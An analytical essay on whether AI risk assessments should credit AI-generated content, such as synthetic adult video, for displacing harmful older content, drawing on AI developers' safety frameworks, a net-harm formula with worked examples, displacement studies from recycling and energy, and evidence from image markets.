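# Counting displaced harms when assessing the net risk of AI-enabled content

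## What it means to count a displaced harm

Some AI-generated content can take the place of material whose making hurts people. For example, someone might watch an AI-generated adult video that shows no real person instead of a video whose performer was coerced. An ordinary assessment of the AI system would list the harms that come with it. Users may make sexual images of a real colleague with the same software, for example, or the developer may have trained it on recordings of abuse. It is much less settled whether the assessor should also subtract something for the coerced video that the viewer didn't watch.

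*Displaced harm* is harm that would have happened without a new product and does not happen because of it. The coercion in the example happened before the viewer chose anything, so the viewer's choice cannot displace it. The choice can affect whether the producer earns enough to do the same again, and perhaps the injury the performer suffers whenever someone else watches the recording. One person's switch therefore displaces very little, but a large audience switching may prevent some filming that would otherwise have gone ahead.

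A *displacement credit* is the amount an assessor subtracts from a product's harms to account for the harm it displaces. Whether a product displaces harm is a question of fact, even if the answer is hard to observe, but an assessor can accept that it does and still refuse the credit, perhaps because the evidence is thin, or because they hold that sparing one woman harm does not make up for harming another. *Gross risk* is the harm a product causes before this subtraction, and *net risk* is the harm that remains after it. Both depend on a *baseline*, the state of the world without the product. The AI video in the example is a *synthetic substitute*, meaning AI-generated content that people use in place of content made with real people.

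### How AI developers measure risk now

The closest concept to this in current AI practice is *marginal risk*, the risk that a system adds compared with a stated baseline. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a method for estimating it. The paper appeared during a dispute over whether developers should publish their models' weights (the trained numbers that let anyone run and alter a model on their own computer). Critics of open release had pointed to dangerous things that open models could do. Kapoor and colleagues asked how much the models added to what people could already do with web search, older software or closed models. For example, an open language model can give accurate information about pandemic pathogens, but that information is also available on the internet.

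Kapoor and colleagues' method has six steps. The assessor identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences that exist without them, gathers evidence of the risk that open models add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When they applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete.

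They also judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, as of early 2024, for software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, even though people had long made such images with Photoshop and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000 of them with older techniques. Open image models still made the problem worse because users could tune them to a particular person, non-experts could then use the tuned model, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. So a new source of harm is not negligible just because much of the same harm already exists.

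Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and that it ignores the opportunity cost of withholding one. A displaced harm would be part of that opportunity cost, since coerced filming that continues because no substitute reached the market is a result of withholding the substitute.

The result of any such comparison depends on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London nonprofit, describes several. Evaluators can compare a model with human performance on the same task, with the world at an earlier date (say, with only the models of 2023), with the company's own previous model, or with a competitor's model. Such comparisons are appealing partly because nobody has good data on the absolute probability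 of a rare catastrophe, while a difference between two situations is easier to estimate. Other industries make comparisons too, but under firmer rules. European transport regulators apply a principle known as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", under which a new system may not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no shared baseline in AI, where each developer picks its own.

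The GovAI brief focuses on the choice of a competitor's model as the point of comparison. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage the most severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) refer to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may protect hardly anyone, and a company may then relax its own. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an OpenAI announcement from April 2025, includes such a provision. The company would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards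 more protective than the rival's.

Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is sensible in general but object to this version of it. One worry is that companies cannot verify what this version requires, which is that the rival's model has crossed a threshold of dangerous capability, that its safeguards really are weaker, and that relaxing their own would leave total risk about the same. Companies struggle to judge dangerous capability even in their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while it was still unsure whether the model required them. Competitive pressure also encourages companies to conclude that they can relax their safeguards without adding much risk.

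The claim that total risk stays the same may also be wrong, because some harms grow with the number of people exposed. If one chatbot gives bad health advice, a second that does the same reaches more people. For deliberate misuse, the claim holds only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues doubt each of these conditions to some degree.

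The brief's last worry would remain even if measurement were perfect. A company with low standards can set the baseline for everyone, and a series of small increases in risk, each defensible alone, can add up to a large one that nobody decided on. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) attributes the same drift to comparing new models with earlier AI and leaving out people who work without AI, which makes growing capacity for harm look like ordinary progress. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes Microsoft for counting the uplift a model gives over available open-weight models, because this makes its assessment depend on how much risk other companies tolerate.

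Company frameworks changed in 2026, but they still take competitors into account. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. For future safeguards, it used to start from a high level and allow itself to do less if others did less, but it now starts lower and does more if others do or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken the protections already in force. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), also puts some checks on marginal reasoning. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if its own share of the total is small. If marginal reasoning plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit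 Trust must approve the risk report.

Google has kept a simpler version of the comparison. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, lets reviewers treat the marginal risk of an external release as "likely low" if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, which suggests that the provision on rivals was still in force.

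These frameworks cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems, not pornography, but their method is relevant here. Their comparisons with rivals are all used to show that a company has added little harm, whereas a displacement argument has to show that the company has reduced harm.

### Two claims that resemble displacement

A company that defends a product by saying "others would supply it anyway" is claiming that the product adds no harm. At best, this defense shows that the product's marginal risk is zero. It can't show that the risk is below zero, and the coerced performer is no better off. The word "net" can obscure this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) assigns minimal "net added risk" to an open model that merely replicates cheap and accessible capabilities. There, "net" means net of what people can get elsewhere, and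 doesn't reflect any reduction in existing harm.

The claim is also a weaker moral defence than it looks. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who breathes asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mine can truthfully argue that its own dust made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

Saying that AI-enabled content has benefits is different from saying that it displaces a harm. Adult video entertains people, image generators save designers time, and open models help researchers, and someone may judge that these benefits outweigh the harms. That requires a way to weigh unlike things, such as convenience for many users against humiliation for a few. Anthropic and Google both provide for weighing benefits against risks, and neither requires that any harm go down. Anthropic now has to explain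 in each risk report whether it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks, and Google allows the benefits of publishing a model's weights to count against the security risks of doing so.

The displacement claim is that the product removes a harm. It weighs injury to performers against injury to other people, so it compares like with like, or nearly so. It can also bring a product's net risk below zero, which the claim about other suppliers never can. But it carries a heavier burden of proof, because whoever makes it has to show that a particular harm would have occurred, that it did not, and that the product is the reason.

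A company cannot claim at full strength both that its product displaces harm and that others would supply the product anyway. Suppose a company launches an eleventh generator of adult video when ten are already on the market. The eleventh may add little harm, because anyone who wanted to misuse it could have used the other ten. By the same reasoning, it displaces little harm, because viewers willing to give up coerced material for a synthetic substitute could already have done so. Both the harm and the credit for displacing harm are larger when measured against a world without any AI video. An assessor can defend either baseline, but cannot defend measuring the harm against the ten rivals and the credit against a world without AI video.

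Risk management has one established idea close to a displacement credit. Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle called "globally at least equivalent", or GALE, under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved equal or greater risk reductions elsewhere. As they describe it, the reduction can come from anywhere, whereas a displacement credit requires that the product causing the harm also cause the reduction. Ziosi and colleagues add that AI developers mostly judge risks one at a time and leave it unclear how to combine them, or whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole system unacceptable. Developers' frameworks therefore have no obvious place for such a credit at present.

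### What the International AI Safety Report counts

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers the harms that AI-generated sexual content adds but leaves out any it removes. It was written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries. It cites estimates that 96% of deepfake videos (synthetic media that show an identifiable real person doing something they did not do) are pornographic, and that 15% of adults in the United Kingdom have seen deepfake pornographic images. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without consent. The report also describes apps that "undress" women in photographs, pupils who use such apps on their classmates, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

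Leaving out displaced harms matters little for deepfakes. The woman in the image is a victim whatever else the viewer might have watched, and a fake nude of a classmate is unlikely to replace commercial pornography made under coercion. The omission matters more for adult material that depicts no real person, which the paper does not discuss either as a source of harm or as a possible way to reduce it. This is partly because of the paper's narrow scope as a survey of emerging risks.

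Bengio and colleagues leave room for counting displaced harms in their discussion of open-weight models. They warn that small marginal increases in risk can compound over successive releases, and they call it complex to estimate how a system "will increase or decrease downstream risk". Marginal risk is a difference, so it can be negative. The practical obstacle is data, as they also find systematic figures on the prevalence and severity of AI-enabled harms too limited to show how much AI raises overall risk. An assessor who cannot measure the harm a product adds will find it even harder to measure the harm it prevents, because prevented harm leaves fewer traces.

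### The argument in five premises

People who favore displacement credits seldom lay out everything the argument needs. In full, it has five premises:

1. The synthetic substitute replaces the older content and does not merely add to it.
2. The content that it replaces was harmful.
3. The substitute's own harms are smaller than the harm it displaces.
4. An assessor may set harm spared to some people against harm done to others.
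5. The evidence for all this is good enough, and it comes from someone whom others have reason to trust with it.

If all five hold, an assessment that ignores displaced harm overstates the damage a product does, and a regulator who relies on it may keep a less harmful product off the market.

Replacement comes first because without it there is no displaced harm to count. In the opening example, the viewer is assumed to watch the AI video instead of the coerced one. Real viewers may watch both, and people who would have watched neither may start with the AI video.

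Much adult video has willing performers. If a substitute does replace those videos, it prevents no injury, and the performers may lose their income. The credit for preventing harm therefore depends on which videos lose viewers, and a fall in total viewing would not show that.

Whether a substitute displaces more harm than it causes matters more to the overall verdict than to whether it earns a credit. If it displaces some harm but causes more, it leaves the world worse off, but an assessor who accepts the other premises should still credit it for the harm it displaces. The substitute's own harms also extend beyond what appears on screen. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found hundreds of child abuse images in an open dataset used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, so a video that shows no real person may still have been made using images of real victims.

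Whether avoiding harm to one person can offset harm to another is a moral question that better data will not answer. The woman whose face a user puts into a deepfake is very likely not the woman who escaped a coerced filming. Under some moral theories, the total harm across both women is what matters, though neither experiences that total. Under others, the second woman's escape does not make the first woman's injury more acceptable.

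Critics who call displacement claims excuses for new harms focus on the premise about evidence. The company that profits from the substitute usually has the most information about what users watch. Williams and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between competitors, where companies lack the information they need and have a commercial interest in one answer. Outsiders can at least test a rival's model, but they have to infer what a viewer would otherwise have watched.

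## How a net assessment is calculated

An assessor can subtract displaced harm using four numbers. N is the number of units of synthetic content that people use, such as hours watched. The harm from each unit is a, and the harm from each unit of older content that disappears is b. The *displacement rate*, d, is the number of units of older content no longer made or used for each unit of synthetic content. At a rate of 0.5, two hours of AI video displace one hour of older video.

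Suppose that without the AI product people would watch Q hours of older content, which would cause Q × b of harm. With the product they watch N synthetic hours, which cause N × a. The older content shrinks by d × N hours, so its harm falls to (Q − d × N) × b. Subtract the total without the product from the total with it, and Q cancels out:

**net harm = N × (a − d × b)**

N × a is the product's gross risk, and N × d × b is the displacement credit. A net risk above zero means that the product increases total harm, and one below zero means that it reduces total harm.

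The result is zero when d equals a/b. This is the *break-even rate*, the displacement rate at which the harm removed equals the harm added. It depends on neither N nor the units of harm. A product's popularity therefore changes the size of its net effect but not whether that effect is good or bad. Two assessors who disagree about how many points of harm an hour of coerced video represents may still agree that it is at least five times as bad as an hour of the synthetic substitute, in which case the break-even rate is at most 0.2. If it is only twice as bad, the substitute has to displace one hour of coerced video for every two hours of its own use to break even.

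### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, people watch 1,000 hours of AI-generated adult video. Each hour does a total of 2 points of harm across everyone the system injures, and an average hour of the older material does 10. The break-even rate is therefore 2/10, or 0.2.

| Assumption | d | b | Harm added | Harm removed | Net harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every synthetic hour replaces an old one | 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 10,000 | −8,000 |
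| Half the synthetic hours are extra viewing | 0.5 | 10 | 2,000 | 5,000 | −3,000 |
| Rebound undoes 40% of the displacement | 0.3 | 10 | 2,000 | 3,000 | −1,000 |
| The hours that disappear were the less harmful ones | 0.3 | 5 | 2,000 | 1,500 | +500 |

The second row corrects for *market expansion*, which is use of the new product by people who would not have used the old one, or by people who use it in addition to the old one. Here 500 of the 1,000 hours are extra viewing, so the new product displaces only 500 hours of viewing of the old one.

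*Rebound* is the part of the displacement that is undone when falling demand lowers the old product's price and other customers buy it. If they take up 200 of the 500 abandoned hours, the old market shrinks by only 300 hours.

The last row changes b. An average of 10 points could come from a market in which half the hours do 15 points of harm and half do 5. If all the viewers who switch come from the milder half, each displaced hour removes 5 points, so the break-even rate rises to 0.4 and a displacement rate of 0.3 falls below it. The AI product causes the same harm in every row, so the whole swing from −8,000 to +500 comes from the credit, which is the part an assessor can observe least well.

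### Use multiplied by harmfulness

Drug policy researchers multiplied use by harmfulness long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Marlatt's *Harm Reduction: Come As You Are* quotes a public health working group that expressed total drug harm as total use times the average harm per unit of use. The group complained that policy had concentrated on use and neglected harmfulness. The drug policy scholars Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter later split use into two parts. The Institute of Medicine's *Principles of Harm Reduction* (2001) gives their formula, in which total harm is the harmfulness of each use, times intensity (how much each user consumes), times prevalence (how many people use). In *Toward a psychology of harm reduction* (1998), MacCoun had already matched a strategy to each factor. A government can discourage people from starting, persuade users to consume less, or make each use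 less dangerous.

A synthetic substitute can change all three factors at once, and in different directions. In another invented example, 100 viewers each watch 10 hours at 10 points of harm an hour, for a total of 10,000 points. After an AI product is released, the audience grows to 120 and each viewer watches 12 hours of old and new content combined, for a total of 1,440 hours. Total harm would fall only if the average dropped below about 6.9 points an hour. A company could truthfully advertise a 30% cut in harm per hour even though total harm had risen slightly, to 10,080 points.

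The Institute of Medicine warns that the factors are not independent. When people believe an activity has become safer, more may start, fewer may stop, and some who had stopped may go back. Someone who avoids pornography because performers may have been coerced could begin watching once no performer is involved.

The size of such responses has to be measured, and research on car safety suggests that they need not cancel the whole benefit. Sam Peltzman found in 1975 that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risk to cancel the gain. According to the Institute of Medicine, however, most later research found that drivers do speed more but that deaths and injuries still fall. One 1993 study estimated that air bags reduced deaths by between 13.8% and 26.1%. Engineers had overestimated the benefit because they ignored the drivers' response.

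### Why replacement is seldom one for one

The displacement rate comes from *life-cycle assessment*, the practice of adding up a product's environmental effects from raw material to disposal. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Market information in life cycle assessment* discusses two versions. An attributional assessment describes the effects that belong to a product, such as the emissions from making it. A consequential assessment estimates what changes because someone makes or buys the product. Only a consequential assessment can include displaced harm, because that harm did not happen.

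Recycling is the standard case. Collecting and melting scrap uses energy, and the environmental benefit comes from the new metal that smelters then do not have to produce. Maier, Geyer and Zink state in *Circular economy rebound* that reuse and recycling help only to the extent that they displace other production. In *Toward Estimating Displaced Primary Production from Recycling*, Zink, Geyer and Startz define the net impact as the impact of the recycled material minus the displacement rate times the impact of whatever it displaces. This is the formula above with N set to one, except that they add up the displaced part separately for each material, because recycled aluminium may replace steel or plastic as well as new aluminium. The same refinement suits AI content, since an hour of AI video may displace a little coerced video, some video with willing performers and a good deal of television,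 each with its own d and b.

Analysts often assume that d is one instead of measuring it. Yang, Duan and colleagues, in *Toward More Realistic Estimates of Product Displacement in Life Cycle Assessment*, describe one-for-one displacement as an idealized assumption that comparative studies often rely on. Zink and colleagues quote a study of building materials in which every kilogram of recycled steel "prevents the emission of 1.2 kg" of carbon dioxide. That is true only if mills make one kilogram less new steel for each kilogram of recycled steel.

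Zink and Geyer (2017), in *Circular Economy Rebound*, gave two reasons why recycled goods may not fully replace new ones, which Lowe, Bimpizas-Pinis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Methods to estimate the circular economy rebound effect*. Buyers may think recycled goods are inferior, so manufacturers produce them in addition to new goods. The extra supply also lowers the prices of both new and recycled goods, so people buy more of both. Zink and Geyer call the whole shortfall in replacement rebound. In the terms of the worked example, poor substitution is a cause of market expansion, and only the price effect is rebound.

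Zink, Geyer and Startz then tried to measure displacement in one market. They estimated how American supply and demand for new and recycled aluminium had responded to prices between 1971 and 2013. They used these estimates to model a sustained 5% increase in the supply of recycled metal, and compared the output of new metal with a run without the increase. In the median results, recycling displaced 12% of its own weight in new aluminium at first and 7% after fifteen years. The uncertainty is very large, and they call the results preliminary. Full displacement was above the 95th percentile throughout, while the lower end of the range was below zero, which would mean that recycling increased the production of new metal.

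The source of the growth also mattered. When the model began with a rise in demand for recycled aluminium instead of supply, 87% of the estimated displacement rates were negative, because output of both metals went up. For AI content, this suggests asking whether a generator draws viewers from older material by being cheap and plentiful, or raises interest in the whole category. In the second case, d could be below zero, and the "credit" would add to the net harm instead of reducing it. Zink returned to the subject in a roundtable written up by Lowe, Genovese and colleagues (2025) as *Revisiting circular economy rebound*, where imperfect substitution is still among the unresolved questions.

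The rebound effect from falling prices probably matters less for free online video than for aluminium, because free video cannot get cheaper. It could matter more for paid material such as custom recordings, live performances and subscriptions.

### How much fossil fuel cleaner energy displaced

The best-known measurement of a displacement rate comes from energy. Planners commonly assume that a unit of energy from a dam or a nuclear plant replaces a unit from coal, oil or gas. York (2012) tested this in *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?*, using data from 132 countries between 1960 and 2009. He related each country's fossil energy use per person to its non-fossil energy use per person, controlling for income and, in fuller versions, for urbanization, manufacturing and the age of the population. He also removed fixed differences between countries and worldwide changes from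 year to year. If displacement were complete, each extra unit of non-fossil energy would come with one less unit of fossil energy.

York found that each extra unit of non-fossil energy displaced much less, between 0.13 and 0.22 units of fossil energy, depending on the controls. For electricity alone the figure was below 0.1, so a country had to generate more than 11 kilowatt-hours from other sources to avoid one from fossil fuel. Nuclear power displaced the most per unit, at 0.16 to 0.22. Wind, solar and other renewables apart from hydropower had no detectable effect, although York cautioned that they were then too small a share of supply for a confident judgment. He attributed the low displacement partly to infrastructure built around fossil fuels and to the fossil fuel industry's political and economic power.

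Later studies have found higher displacement rates in some places, but still below one for one. Hu and Cheng (2017), in *Displacement efficiency of alternative energy and trans-provincial imported electricity in China*, re-estimated York's global figure for electricity at 0.136 with their own model and found 0.23 for China between 1995 and 2014. The rate varied widely by region. In the four regional grids where alternative sources supplied more than about a tenth of the electricity, each unit of alternative electricity displaced between 0.49 and 0.89 units of fossil power, while the other two grids showed no significant displacement. They put rebound between 10% and 50% but said the estimate needed more rigorous work. Six grids are too few to establish a threshold, but the pattern is a reason not to assume that a rate measured while a substitute is marginal will hold once it is common. Sikirica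 (2024), in *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, extended the data to 146 countries and to 2021 and again found only partial displacement worldwide, with higher rates in middle-ranking economies than in the richest ones.

The most optimistic reply comes from *Decarbonizing energy* (Karlilar Pata and Balcilar, 2024), which studied 36 mostly rich countries from 2000 to 2020 and concluded that a 1.15% increase in renewable capacity displaces 1% of fossil capacity. But the study measured each source as a share of total generating capacity, and shares have to add up to 100%. If a country with 80 units of fossil capacity and 20 of renewables builds 20 more units of renewables and closes no fossil plants, its fossil share still drops from 80% to 67%, and its renewable share rises by the same amount. Likewise, a falling share of coerced material on a video site would be weak evidence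 that less of it exists.

Another mistake is to measure displacement by comparing the old product's level before and after the new one arrives. According to Argus Media's report on *Global Electricity Review 2026*, by the energy think tank Ember, clean generation grew by 887 terawatt-hours in 2025 and demand by 849, while fossil generation fell by 0.2%. *Clean energy pushes fossil-fuel power into reverse for 'first time ever'* (Lempriere, 2026) says Ember regards this as the first such fall caused by a structural shift to clean power rather than by an economic crisis or other one-off event. Compared with the year before, clean growth seems to have displaced only about 38 terawatt-hours of fossil generation, or 4% of its own size. But if demand would have risen just as much without it, and fossil plants would have met that demand, clean growth displaced all 887 terawatt-hours, nearly all of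 it by preventing an increase in fossil generation. Coerced filming could likewise hold steady while a substitute was displacing a lot of it, or fall for reasons unrelated to the substitute, such as police raids.

Neither electricity nor aluminium is a close model for video. Some viewers care a great deal whether the person on screen is real, while nobody can tell a solar kilowatt-hour from a coal one once it is in the grid. This difference would make d lower for video. But viewers have only so many hours in a day, while a growing economy can always find uses for more power, and this would make d higher.

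The corrections an assessor still has to make also depend on the kind of evidence used to estimate d. York's figures cover whole countries, so they already include market expansion and rebound, and taking another 40% off for rebound would count it twice. A survey of whether viewers now watch less of the older material measures their own switching but misses other people who start watching it when the price drops.

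### Which hours disappear

The figure b has to be the harm of the particular hours that disappear. Millstein and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle when they estimate the benefits of American wind and solar power. They write that the value of displacing emissions equals the damage that would have occurred without the displacement. Using the average emissions of all power plants would be wrong, because when the wind picks up, some plants keep running and others stop, and the benefit depends on how dirty the ones that stop are.

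In transport, the choice of comparison can change the result. Utrecht University's *The road to circularity is paved with unintended rebound effects* reports that shared e-scooters produced 19% more emissions than the transport they displaced. A scooter ride saves substantial emissions if it replaces a car journey but none if it replaces a walk. Comparing scooters only with cars would therefore wrongly suggest that they reduced emissions.

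In adult video, b depends on which viewers switch and which producers then film less. Viewers who worry about consent may be the quickest to choose a synthetic substitute, and they may already have been avoiding the worst material. Another part of the Danish report, *Product substitution*, treats supply elasticity (how strongly a producer's output responds to a change in the market) as a measure of actual substitution. If revenue falls, the producers with the highest costs are likely to quit first. A studio that pays its performers properly may have higher costs than one that coerces them, so the better studio could be the one to close. Alternatively, a coercive operation that exists only for quick money might quit as soon as revenue shrinks, which would put b above the average. With b at 15 and d still at 0.3, the worked example comes to −2,500 instead of +500. An assessor who uses the market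 average implicitly assumes that neither effect is stronger.

### Old recordings, one-off harms and who bears them

Displaced harm arrives at different times, because each later viewing of a recording can injure the performer again. Suppose that, of the 10 points in the worked example, 8 come from filming and 2 from each later viewing, and that the product replaces 0.3 old hours for each of its own. In the first year, the producers have already filmed their material, so viewers who switch spare the performers only the 2 points from viewing. The net result is 1,000 × (2 − 0.3 × 2), or +1,400. If the producers then cut their filming in proportion, the net result is −1,000 in each later year. Total harm since the launch is still 400 points higher after two years, but 600 points lower after three. If the producers never cut back, total harm rises by 1,400 points every year.

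Existing recordings would stay in circulation even if all filming stopped. An assessor who calculates b by dividing all the harm the market does in a year by the hours filmed that year therefore credits the substitute with ending harm that will continue.

Some of the substitute's own harms do not grow with use, and the formula omits them unless the assessor adds a term for them. For example, a developer who trains an image generator on photographs of real victims wrongs them before anyone uses the product. If the assessor sets that harm at 500 points, a product that removes a net 1 point per hour needs 500 hours of use to offset it. Popularity can change the sign of the result only by offsetting a fixed harm like this, and only if the product is already past its break-even rate.

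A total also hides who gains and who loses. The −1,000 in the third row of the table combines 2,000 points of added harm, perhaps to victims of deepfakes, with 3,000 points of harm spared to performers. Air bags had a milder version of this effect. The 1993 study that found fewer deaths overall also found that deaths shifted from people inside cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The Institute of Medicine says there was no public discussion of this shift, perhaps because the gain to the driver was much easier to see. It also says that society may give some groups' interests, such as children's, more weight than others'. Showing the two figures separately lets readers who object to adding up harms to different people see what the total contains.

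### Reporting a range when d is unknown

For most AI products, nobody knows d. Zink and colleagues faced the same problem in recycling. They recommended that analysts calculate the impact across a range of reasonable displacement rates and, in studies that compare ways of handling waste, publish the break-even rate for each kind of impact. The reader then needs to judge only whether d is likely to be above or below the break-even rate, which is easier than estimating d.

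In the worked example the assessor is unsure whether b is 5 or 10, so the break-even rate lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If the evidence allows any displacement rate from 0 to 0.5, net harm lies between +2,000 and −3,000, and the assessor should report that its sign is unknown. Even an imprecise study could settle the sign. If it showed that d is at least 0.5, net harm would lie between −500 and −8,000, so the product would reduce harm even if b is only 5. If it showed that d is at most 0.15, net harm would be at least +500, so the product would increase harm.

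The midpoint of the range is a poor substitute for such evidence. A displacement rate of 0.5, halfway between none and full, gives −3,000 when b is 10, but that figure reflects only a lack of knowledge about d. The range should also extend below zero if there is any reason to think that the new product draws people to the old one. At d = −0.1 and b = 10, the result is +3,000. The assessor should not vary d and b independently, because the viewers who are easiest to win over may be the ones whose viewing did least harm, so a high displacement rate may come with a low b.

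The estimate of d still needs evidence. Viau and colleagues (2020) say that a credible model of substitution in waste treatment has to account for the amount of the secondary product, how well it can replace the original, and how demand and markets respond. A count of downloads or hours watched measures only the first of these. The GHG Protocol's *Estimating and Reporting Avoided Emissions* gives companies a framework for claims that their products prevent greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere, and it covers negative impacts as well as positive ones. A developer who applied the same rule to AI content would publish the added harm beside the credit for displaced harm, along with the displacement rate that the credit assumes. Markets for images, music and writing are a closer guide to that rate than markets for aluminium or coal.

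## Does AI-generated content replace human work or add to it?

The best measurements of how AI-generated content affects competing work come from markets for pictures and books. AI has added a large amount of new material to those markets, and this has coincided with people who work without AI uploading less, getting less attention or earning less. Research on AI-generated pornography is much thinner. So far, researchers have found who uses the material, but not what those people would otherwise have watched.

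### Illustrators after the launch of an image generator

Pixiv is the world's largest site for sharing art in the style of Japanese comics and animation, with more than 100 million registered users as of 2024. In October 2022 the American company Anlatan released an image generator, NovelAI, that produced pictures in that style for as little as $10 a month. A month later 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comics. The share was lower for comics because a character has to keep the same hair and clothes from panel to panel, and the generator changed such details from one image to the next, even when the user gave it the same instructions.

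*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) uses this gap to estimate how AI affected artists who kept working without it. Its method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over the same period. Holidays, seasons and changes to the site should affect illustrators and comic artists alike, so if the two groups followed similar trends before the launch and diverged afterwards, AI is the likely reason. The data cover 10.5 million posts made from April 2021 to March 2023 by about 735,000 people who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5% of them adopted AI as their main tool.

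After the launch, illustrators uploaded 10.1% fewer posts a month than expected from the trend among comic artists, or 11.3% fewer if AI-generated posts are excluded. Uploads fell 14.3% among illustrators who mostly linked their posts to sites where they earned money, and 9.4% among the rest. They fell about 15% among the most productive 1% but rose about 7% among the less productive half. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. Earlier studies that followed only prominent artists found drops of 21% to 38%, so a displacement rate estimated from such artists is likely to be too high for the whole market.

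Kim and colleagues traced the fall to two causes. The first is lost attention, which they measured with bookmarks, the posts viewers save to a personal collection. Artists on Pixiv turn attention into income by selling subscriptions and commissions. After the launch, each human-made illustration received between 28.5% and 32.4% fewer bookmarks a month, relative to comics. AI pictures attracted nearly as much interest as human ones. Among illustrations no more than three months old, AI pictures averaged 63 bookmarks a month and human-made ones averaged 75. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024), an earlier study of Pixiv, found that bookmarks for AI works grew in step with the number of those works, so viewers were not ignoring them as spam, though they left few comments.

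The second cause is direct competition. Most art on Pixiv borrows characters from a series or game, and AI users posted far more images in some of these franchises than in others. For each franchise, Kim and colleagues divided the monthly number of AI illustrations after the launch by the monthly number of all illustrations before it. Their estimates imply that where this ratio was 0.5 instead of zero, bookmarks per post fell by about another 45% and uploads by about another 7%. The link with bookmarks is statistically strong, but the link with uploads is weaker and could be chance (p = 0.075).

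The most exposed illustrators also changed what they drew. They used fewer of the descriptive tags common on AI pictures and spread their work over more franchises. Producers who face a cheap substitute may therefore switch to work that AI does badly instead of stopping. If coercive producers did the same, a researcher who looked only at the kinds of video that AI makes well would wrongly conclude that filming had fallen.

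### A rough displacement rate for pictures

The totals in the Pixiv study allow a crude estimate of a displacement rate. Established users posted about 9.5 million human-made illustrations over the two years, or roughly 400,000 a month, so a 10% fall is about 40,000 a month. Newcomers who posted mostly AI illustrations uploaded about 690,000 works in the six months after the launch, or roughly 115,000 a month. On these figures, established users posted about one fewer human-made picture for every three works the newcomers added, a displacement rate of about 0.35, and the total number of pictures increased greatly.

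The estimate depends on using comic artists as the comparison group. If AI also discouraged them, the true loss among illustrators was larger than estimated. The loss could also be smaller than estimated, especially for attention, because viewers tired of AI pictures may have moved to comics. Illustrations collected about seven times as many bookmarks as comics over the period. If only 4% of those bookmarks had moved to comics, comics would have gained about 27%, and illustrations would have appeared to lose a quarter of their bookmarks relative to comics.

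The study also ends six months after the launch, and some illustrators may have posted elsewhere, so fewer uploads to Pixiv do not necessarily mean that illustrators drew less. The gap between comics and illustrations depends on a weakness of 2022 software, so researchers may not find a similar comparison group for newer tools.

### What buyers of images do

Purchases of stock images are better evidence of replacement than views on Pixiv, because a buyer usually needs only one image, while a viewer can look at both AI and human pictures for free. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large marketplace for stock images. *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026) explains that in December 2022 the marketplace announced that artists could sell labelled AI-generated images, but it kept AI out of certain markets, which provide a comparison group. Stanford Graduate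 School of Business reports that the total number of images for sale rose steeply, the number of human-made images fell dramatically, and customers chose AI images over human ones. Buyers also gained better and more varied images.

Companies that commission art may switch even more completely, since a firm that generates the one drawing it needs has no reason to order another. The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI* describes a survey of Japanese freelancers in which 9.3% of the artists and other creative workers who responded reported losing between 10% and 50% of their income to AI over the past year, and 2.7% reported losing more than half. Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports a spring 2026 survey of about 300 Japanese creators in which 22% said that AI had reduced their income, most often because companies placed fewer orders. In both surveys,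 respondents judged the cause themselves, and people who have lost work may be more likely to respond.

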